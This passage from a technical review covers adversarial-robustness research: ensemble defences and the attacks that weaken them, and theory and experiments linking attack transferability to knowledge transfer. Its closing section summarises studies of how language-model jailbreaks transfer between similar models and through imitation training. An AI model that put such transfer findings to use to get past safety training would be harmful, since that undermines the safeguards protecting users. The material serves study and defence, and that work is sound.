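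The lab also combined TRS with adversarial training. At ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10, an ensemble with adversarial training alone scored 76.1% under PGD, and adding TRS raised this to 76.6%. Both scores count only images the ensemble classified correctly before the attack. On the same basis, TRS without adversarial training would score about 17% (15.1 out of 86.7). Adversarial training therefore accounts for most of the combination's robustness, at least under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10.

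TRS helped more at some other settings. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, it raised the CIFAR-10 score from 88.4% to 90.7%. In the MNIST transfer test at ε = 0.40, twice the budget used in adversarial training, it raised accuracy from 8.1% to 98.5%. But under FGSM at ε = 0.04 on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 58.0%.

### A version with guarantees

Accuracy under known attacks can fall as soon as someone finds a better attack. In a second ensemble defence, the lab instead sought guarantees against every attack within a straight-line distance r. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, define a model's margin as its confidence in the right label minus its confidence in a wrong one. An ensemble of equally weighted models is safe within r if, for every wrong label:

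length of the average margin gradient ≤ (average margin) / r − βr

It cannot be safe if the length exceeds (average margin)/r + βr for any wrong label. Here β limits how fast the gradients of the models' confidences change, and a smaller β brings the two conditions closer together.

Diversity Regularized Training (DRT) trains the base models on noisy images with two extra loss terms. One penalises the length of the sum of two models' margin gradients, and the other rewards large margins. Gradients that point in opposite directions have a shorter sum, so DRT encourages opposite gradients, which TRS avoids. The trained ensemble labels an image by a vote over many noisy copies, a method called randomised smoothing. The more decisive the vote, the larger the perturbation that is guaranteed not to change the label.

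On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 1.5, the lab could guarantee the right label for 21.9% of images with a single model, 24.2% with an ordinary ensemble of three, and 30.3% with DRT. On ImageNet at a distance of 2, DRT raised the share from 28.2% to 30.4%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 55.2% to 49.8%.

### Stronger attacks on ensembles

In *MORA* (2022), Yu, Gao and Xu argued that standard attacks make ensemble defences look stronger than they are. One reason is that most of these ensembles average their base models' predicted probabilities. When a model is very confident, small changes to the input hardly affect its probabilities, so the attacker gets almost no gradient to follow. The other reason is that the defences train their base models to have different gradients, which partly cancel when an attacker adds them up.

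An attacker doesn't need to fool most of the base models, however. Suppose there are two possible labels, and two base models give the right one a probability of 60% while a third gives it 5%. The average is 42%, so an ensemble that averages probabilities is wrong even though two of its three members are right. When Yu and colleagues attacked ensembles of this kind with eight members, fooling three was often enough. This leaves a gap in the case for TRS, because its theorems only limit how often two models fail together, and an averaged ensemble can fail when just one member does.

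Their attack, MORA, reweights the base models at every step. A model gets more weight if a change in its margin would greatly change the ensemble's margin, and no weight once the attack has fooled it. The attack follows a mixture of this weighted signal and the ensemble's own loss. The table gives results for three-model ensembles on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks for testing defences.

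| Defence | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 92.9% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| GAL | 89.4% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 92.0% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| TRS, retrained | 70.0% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% |

Yu and colleagues first measured TRS's accuracy at 19.7% with a weaker evaluation, about 12 percentage points higher than with the stronger one. At ε = 0.02, MORA reduced the accuracy of most ensemble defences they tested to or near 0%.

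These results do not settle which defence is better. Yu and colleagues had no trained TRS models to download, so they trained their own with the lab's code. Their version reached only 70.0% accuracy on clean images, against the lab's 86.7%, and 14.0% under PGD, against the lab's 50.5% at the same budget. It was already far behind DVERGE before they used MORA, which cut the PGD accuracy of TRS by 46% and that of DVERGE by 43%. If the lab's original ensemble lost the same share as their TRS version, it would fall from 50.5% to about 27%, but that is only a guess. It is safer to conclude that PGD overestimated the robustness of TRS and that the original results were hard to reproduce.

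Yu and colleagues also raised accuracy under MORA without retraining the models, by adding up the base models' raw scores before converting them into probabilities. Accuracy rose from 7.6% to 12.1% for TRS and from 25.3% to 36.8% for DVERGE.

Later ensemble defences have had similar problems. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested a method that combines the intermediate layers of one network, which processes an image at several noisy resolutions. Attacks tailored to the defence reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62% to 11% at ε = 8/255. Re-tests need checking too, because an earlier version of this report contained a bug that made the perturbations ten times too large.

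### TRS with adversarial training in 2025

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, compared TRS with newer defences, all combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about the usual budget for that dataset, TRS scored 80.4% on clean images and 39.1% under AutoAttack. That 39.1% was higher than ADP (36.1%) and GAL (34.7%), but lower than DVERGE (44.3%) and a newer method, FASTEN (47.7%). The ranking may partly reflect the training set-up, because ADP, GAL and TRS used a different optimiser from the others and trained against attacks on the whole ensemble. The main comparison also has no ensemble with adversarial training alone, so we can't tell from it whether adding TRS helps.

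The team's own method, Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training (CEAT), had the best result, with 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.7% on clean images. When training each model in an ensemble of three, CEAT gives extra weight to images on which the other two disagree, because the model being trained then has the deciding vote. CEAT has no term for dissimilar gradients, yet it had the lowest attack success rates when the team tested transfer between base models. This suggests that low transfer can be a by-product of making each base model more robust. Adding CEAT's loss terms to TRS raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.1% to 45.7% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point.

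Adding more base models does not always help either. When Yu and colleagues attacked DVERGE ensembles with adversarial training at ε = 0.03, accuracy fell from 42.7% with three members to 39.4% with eight, although accuracy on clean images rose from 83.8% to 86.7%.

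## Do models that share weaknesses also share useful knowledge?

If one attack fools two models, the models may have learned some of the same patterns, and one might be easy to adapt to the other's task. Liang and colleagues tried to prove this link in both directions. They compared a source model, trained on one task, with a reference model trained directly on a second task. In their theory, fine-tuning leaves the source model unchanged and fits an affine map that multiplies its outputs by constants and adds constants.

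### Two measures of attack transfer

Let δ_F be the strongest perturbation within the budget against model F, and δ_G the strongest against model G. The first measure is:

α1 = average over inputs of (change in G's output under δ_F) / (change in G's output under δ_G)

This measure is 1 if an attack built on F changes G's output as much as a white-box attack on G does, and 0 if it doesn't change G's output at all. Unlike the definition of transfer in *TRS*, the measure counts any change in the output, even if the label stays the same.

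The second measure, α2, ignores the size of the movement and looks at its direction. Let u be the direction in which δ_F moves F's outputs and v the direction in which it moves G's, both scaled to length 1. Then:

α2 = ‖average over inputs of u vᵀ‖

u vᵀ is the table of products of each entry of u with each entry of v, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries. The products add up if a given movement in F's outputs always comes with the same movement in G's, and cancel if there is no consistent relation. Both measures lie between 0 and 1, but α2 can reach 1 only if each model's outputs always move along a single line. Two identical models whose outputs move equally often in ten perpendicular directions have an α2 of 1/√10, or 0.32, so a low value does not always mean a poor match.

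Liang and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why α1 is not enough. The reference model computes x², and the source model computes sgn(x)·x², which equals x² for positive inputs and −x² for negative ones. The inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1]. For both models, the strongest attack pushes x away from zero and changes the output by the same amount, so α1 = 1. This attack raises both outputs when x is positive, but when x is negative it raises the reference model's output and lowers the source model's. The two cases cancel, so α2 = 0.

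Fine-tuning cannot fix the mismatch. The best affine fit to x² gives the source model a weight of zero and always outputs 1/3, the average of x². Its mean squared error is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, the same as without the source model. On [0, 2], the two functions are identical, both measures are 1, and the source model already does the new task perfectly. Whether two models share knowledge therefore depends on the data as well as the models.

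### From shared attacks to a low fine-tuning loss

The proof has three steps, which link attacks to gradients, gradients to outputs, and outputs to the loss on the new task.

Theorem 3.1 concerns how well an affine map can make the source model's gradients match the reference model's. (For a model with several outputs, "gradients" here means the full table of how each output responds to each input.) The smallest possible mismatch is:

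gradient mismatch = (length of the reference model's gradients) × √(1 − Q)

Q works like R² in a regression. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the reference model's squared gradients that the source model's gradients can account for. If Q is 0.75, the mismatch is half as long as the gradients themselves. Liang and colleagues show that Q can be written entirely in terms of attacks, using how strongly each attack transfers, how consistently the outputs move together, and how large the models' gradients are. In the x² example on [−1, 1], Q is 0.

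Theorem 3.2 connects gradients with outputs. Two functions that agree at one point and have similar gradients everywhere cannot drift far apart, because the difference between them is the sum of the gradient differences along the way. The theorem gives a limit in each direction:

output mismatch ≤ 2B² · [gradient mismatch on shifted data + β²(B − τ)²]

gradient mismatch ≤ 3n · [(2/τ²) · output mismatch on shifted data + β²τ²]

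The mismatches are mean squares. B is the radius of the region that contains the data, n is the number of input values, and β is the smoothness of the difference between the models. "Shifted" means each input may have moved by up to τ. The β term in the first line disappears once τ reaches B. Smoothness matters because it rules out tiny zigzags like those in the saw-toothed boundaries.

Theorem 3.3 bounds how much the source model's fine-tuning loss changes when it is measured against the true answers instead of the reference model. The change is at most the reference model's error, so a poor reference model makes the comparison less informative.

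The steps are sound, but the bounds in Theorem 3.2 are very loose. For a CIFAR-10-sized image with pixel values from 0 to 1, 3n is 9,216 and 2B² can be as large as 1,536. The theory also assumes that perturbations are small enough for each model to behave linearly and that fine-tuning changes nothing inside the source model.

The two practical measures, α1 and α2, also differ from Q because they use only the strongest attack. Q depends on that attack, the strongest attack perpendicular to it, and so on through every direction that moves the outputs. Suppose the reference model outputs (2u, v) and the source model outputs (2u, 0). The strongest attack on either model changes u, so α1 and α2 are both 1, yet no affine map can recover v from the source model's output. In simulations with small networks, Liang and colleagues found that the strongest attack was more informative than the next one,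 which supports using only the strongest attack but doesn't prove that it is enough.

The link between attack transfer and knowledge transfer also depends on which model the attacker uses to build the attack. If the attacker builds it on the reference model and tries it on the source model, good attack transfer implies good knowledge transfer, and vice versa. If the attacker starts from the source model instead, good attack transfer implies good knowledge transfer only when the source model has at least as many outputs as the reference model.

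### Four or five models at a time

In the main image experiment, Liang and colleagues trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 as source models and fine-tuned the last layer of each on STL-10, a similar dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images. They built attacks on a reference model, a ResNet-18 trained only on STL-10, and tested them on the source models.

| Source model | Accuracy on STL-10 | α1 at ε = 0.1 | α1 at ε = 2/255 |
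|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.3% | 0.346 | 0.099 |
| LeNet | 45.7% | 0.324 | 0.211 |
| AlexNet | 55.1% | 0.337 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-18 | 76.6% | 0.538 | 0.274 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 0.614 | 0.195 |

At ε = 0.1, α1 separates the two ResNets from the rest but does not rank the other three, whose accuracy ranges from 28% to 55%. Since the reference model is also a ResNet, α1 may be picking up similar design rather than shared knowledge. And ε = 0.1 is about 25/255, far from the tiny perturbations in the theory. At 2/255, which is closer, LeNet has a higher α1 than ResNet-50 despite adapting much less well. (Another table in the paper, for FGSM attacks, swaps the accuracies of LeNet and AlexNet, so one of the two tables has the wrong labels.)

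A cleaner experiment keeps the architecture fixed. Liang and colleagues trained five ResNet-18 source models on CIFAR-10 subsets with different mixes of animals and vehicles, and used a reference model trained only on STL-10's vehicles. This time they built the attacks on the source models. As the source data became more like the reference data, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 45.0% to 81.8%, but α1 rose only slightly, from 0.310 to 0.358.

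For text, the researchers took four BERT language models trained to classify short film reviews, Yelp reviews, news topics and fake news, and adapted each to IMDB film reviews. With attacks built on the IMDB model, α1 fell from 0.743 for the film-review model to 0.028 for the fake-news model, while accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 84.1%. They fine-tuned every layer of these models, which the theory doesn't cover. The models adapted well even though all the α2 values were below 0.004, whereas in the x² example an α2 of zero meant the source model was useless.

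The correlations quoted in the paper look much weaker than the relationship shown in its tables because, according to the appendix, they are calculated across individual images or batches of text, not whole models.

| Experiment | Models | Correlation of α1 with accuracy, across models | Quoted score | What the quoted score compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five network designs | 5 | 0.86 | −0.51 | α1 and fine-tuned loss, per image |
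| Animals and vehicles | 5 | 0.95 | −0.06 | α1 and fine-tuned loss, per image |
| Text, attacks built on reference model | 4 | 0.95 | 0.27 | α1 and confidence, per batch |
| Text, attacks built on source models | 4 | 0.90 | 0.27 | α1 and confidence, per batch |

A negative score is expected for the image tests, because a lower loss means better knowledge transfer. But −0.06 is practically zero. Liang and colleagues attribute this near-zero score to noise in the per-image measurements, yet they call it a "negative strong correlation" in the figure's caption.

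The correlations across models are more relevant to the question, because the theorems concern averages over a dataset. They are high, but each is calculated from only four or five points. With five models, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.99. Repeating the first experiment with other attacks and budgets gives correlations between 0.71 and 0.97, but these repeats use the same five source models, so they add little independent evidence.

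Liang and colleagues also changed attack transfer deliberately by training source models with a penalty on gradient similarity to the reference model, the same idea as GAL. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 2 lowered α1 from 0.394 to 0.370 and accuracy on STL-10 from 73.9% to 71.6%. At a weight of 5, both rose slightly. This experiment is better evidence of a causal link than the other tests, but the effects are small, and the penalty could make a model worse for unrelated reasons.

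### Do robust models adapt better?

A year after the ICML paper, Li's lab argued in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) that the adversarially trained models of Salman and colleagues adapted better because of regularisation, not robustness itself. Regularisation is anything in training that restricts which functions a model can learn. Adversarial training can have this effect, and so can penalising a network's weights or adding random noise to its training images.

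Their counterexample relies on natural images occupying only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. Both the old task and the new one test a model on this surface, but an attack can move an input off it. Changing the model's behaviour off the surface can therefore make it much more or less robust without affecting its accuracy on either task. This means robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good knowledge transfer.

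Their positive result is a bound:

(loss on the new task after fine-tuning) − (loss on the original task) ≤ d

The quantity d is the largest gap between the two tasks' losses across all the feature extractors (networks without their last layer) that the training method could produce. Each loss is measured with the best last layer for that task. Stronger regularisation leaves fewer possible extractors, so d can only stay the same or fall. Xu and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some new task reaches this limit exactly.

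They tested the idea by transferring ResNet-18 networks from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. When they varied the size of the last layer's weights, which indirectly regularises the rest of the network, robustness and knowledge transfer correlated at about −0.9. Penalties applied directly to the feature extractor also improved transfer and, when strong, reduced robustness. Rotating or shifting the training images, which is not regularisation under their theory, had no clear effect.

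The −0.9 is probably inflated by how Xu and colleagues score transfer. They subtract a model's accuracy on the original task from its accuracy on the new one, then compare the result with an ordinary model's. If heavy regularisation cuts accuracy on the original task from 95% to 85% and leaves accuracy on the new task unchanged, the score rises by 10 points. Robust accuracy will tend to fall too, because images the model misclassifies without an attack can't count towards it. But they found that some regularised models also beat both ordinary and adversarially trained ones on plain accuracy on the new task, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole benefit.

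This is consistent with the earlier theorems because robustness is a property of one model, while α1 and α2 compare two. A fragile source model can still share the reference model's weaknesses, and the ICML theory would then predict that it adapts well.

### Attack transfer as a measure of similarity

A much larger comparison supports the suspicion that network design affected the five-model test. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy. For each pair, the researchers built attacks against each model, tested them on the other, and took the logarithm of the average percentage of images fooled, counting only images that both models had classified correctly before the attack.

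Copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting weights scored 4.23, which means attacks on one copy fooled another about 69% of the time. ResNet-50s trained with different methods scored 3.27, or 26%, and the average across the 69 designs was 2.73, or 15%. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, affected similarity most, and the design of the input layer also mattered. Attack transfer reflects something models have in common, but much of it comes from how they are built.

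Hwang and colleagues also tested whether knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs, works better when the two models are similar. They trained 25 small vision transformers, each with a different teacher, and compared the students' accuracy with how well attacks transferred between student and teacher. The overall correlation was −0.32 and not statistically significant. It was +0.70 (p = 0.078) among transformer teachers and −0.51 (p = 0.030) among the other teachers. The most accurate student had a convolutional teacher.

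They suggest that a similar teacher is easier to follow, while a very different one acts as a regulariser. This explanation is a guess, and the p-values imply a sample of only about seven transformer teachers. The result doesn't refute the ICML theorems, because distillation differs from fitting an affine map to a fixed source model. But it is evidence against using attack transfer as a general way to predict which model will pass on the most useful knowledge.

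### Shared representations in language models

Two models can contain the same knowledge but store it differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Koyejo from the ICML paper, analyses two networks that compute exactly the same function. One network's internal representation is a linear transformation of the other's, and its last layer undoes the transformation. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly, because the networks give the same output for every input. But an attack that alters the internal representation directly usually fails on the other network. If the transformation is a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the typical effect on the second network is about 3.5% of the effect on the first, and it is as likely to help as to harm.

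An affine map could convert either representation into the other, so these networks share all their knowledge, as the ICML paper defines it. The link between knowledge and weaknesses therefore applies to attacks on inputs, not to attacks on a model's internals. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models and in ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random initialization.

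Other researchers have looked for the link in jailbreaks, prompts that get past a language model's safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open-weight models. They called two models similar if harmless prompts that were close together in one model's representations were also close together in the other's. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all the highly similar pairs and between some dissimilar ones.

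They then trained some models to imitate other models' answers to harmless prompts. The imitators' internal representations became more like those of the models they copied, and attacks transferred better between them. This is the most direct evidence that a model can acquire some of another model's weaknesses along with its useful behaviour, although it comes from only three pairs of models.

Similarity may be a poor guide when models come from different families. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of +0.91 between similarity and attack transfer for language models in the same family, but −0.34 for models in different families. The correlation also changed sign for three other measures of similarity. Hwang and colleagues' distillation results likewise showed a positive correlation within the transformer family and a negative one outside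 it. A test that mixes families, such as the ICML paper's comparison of five network designs, could therefore show a positive or a negative correlation depending on which models it includes.
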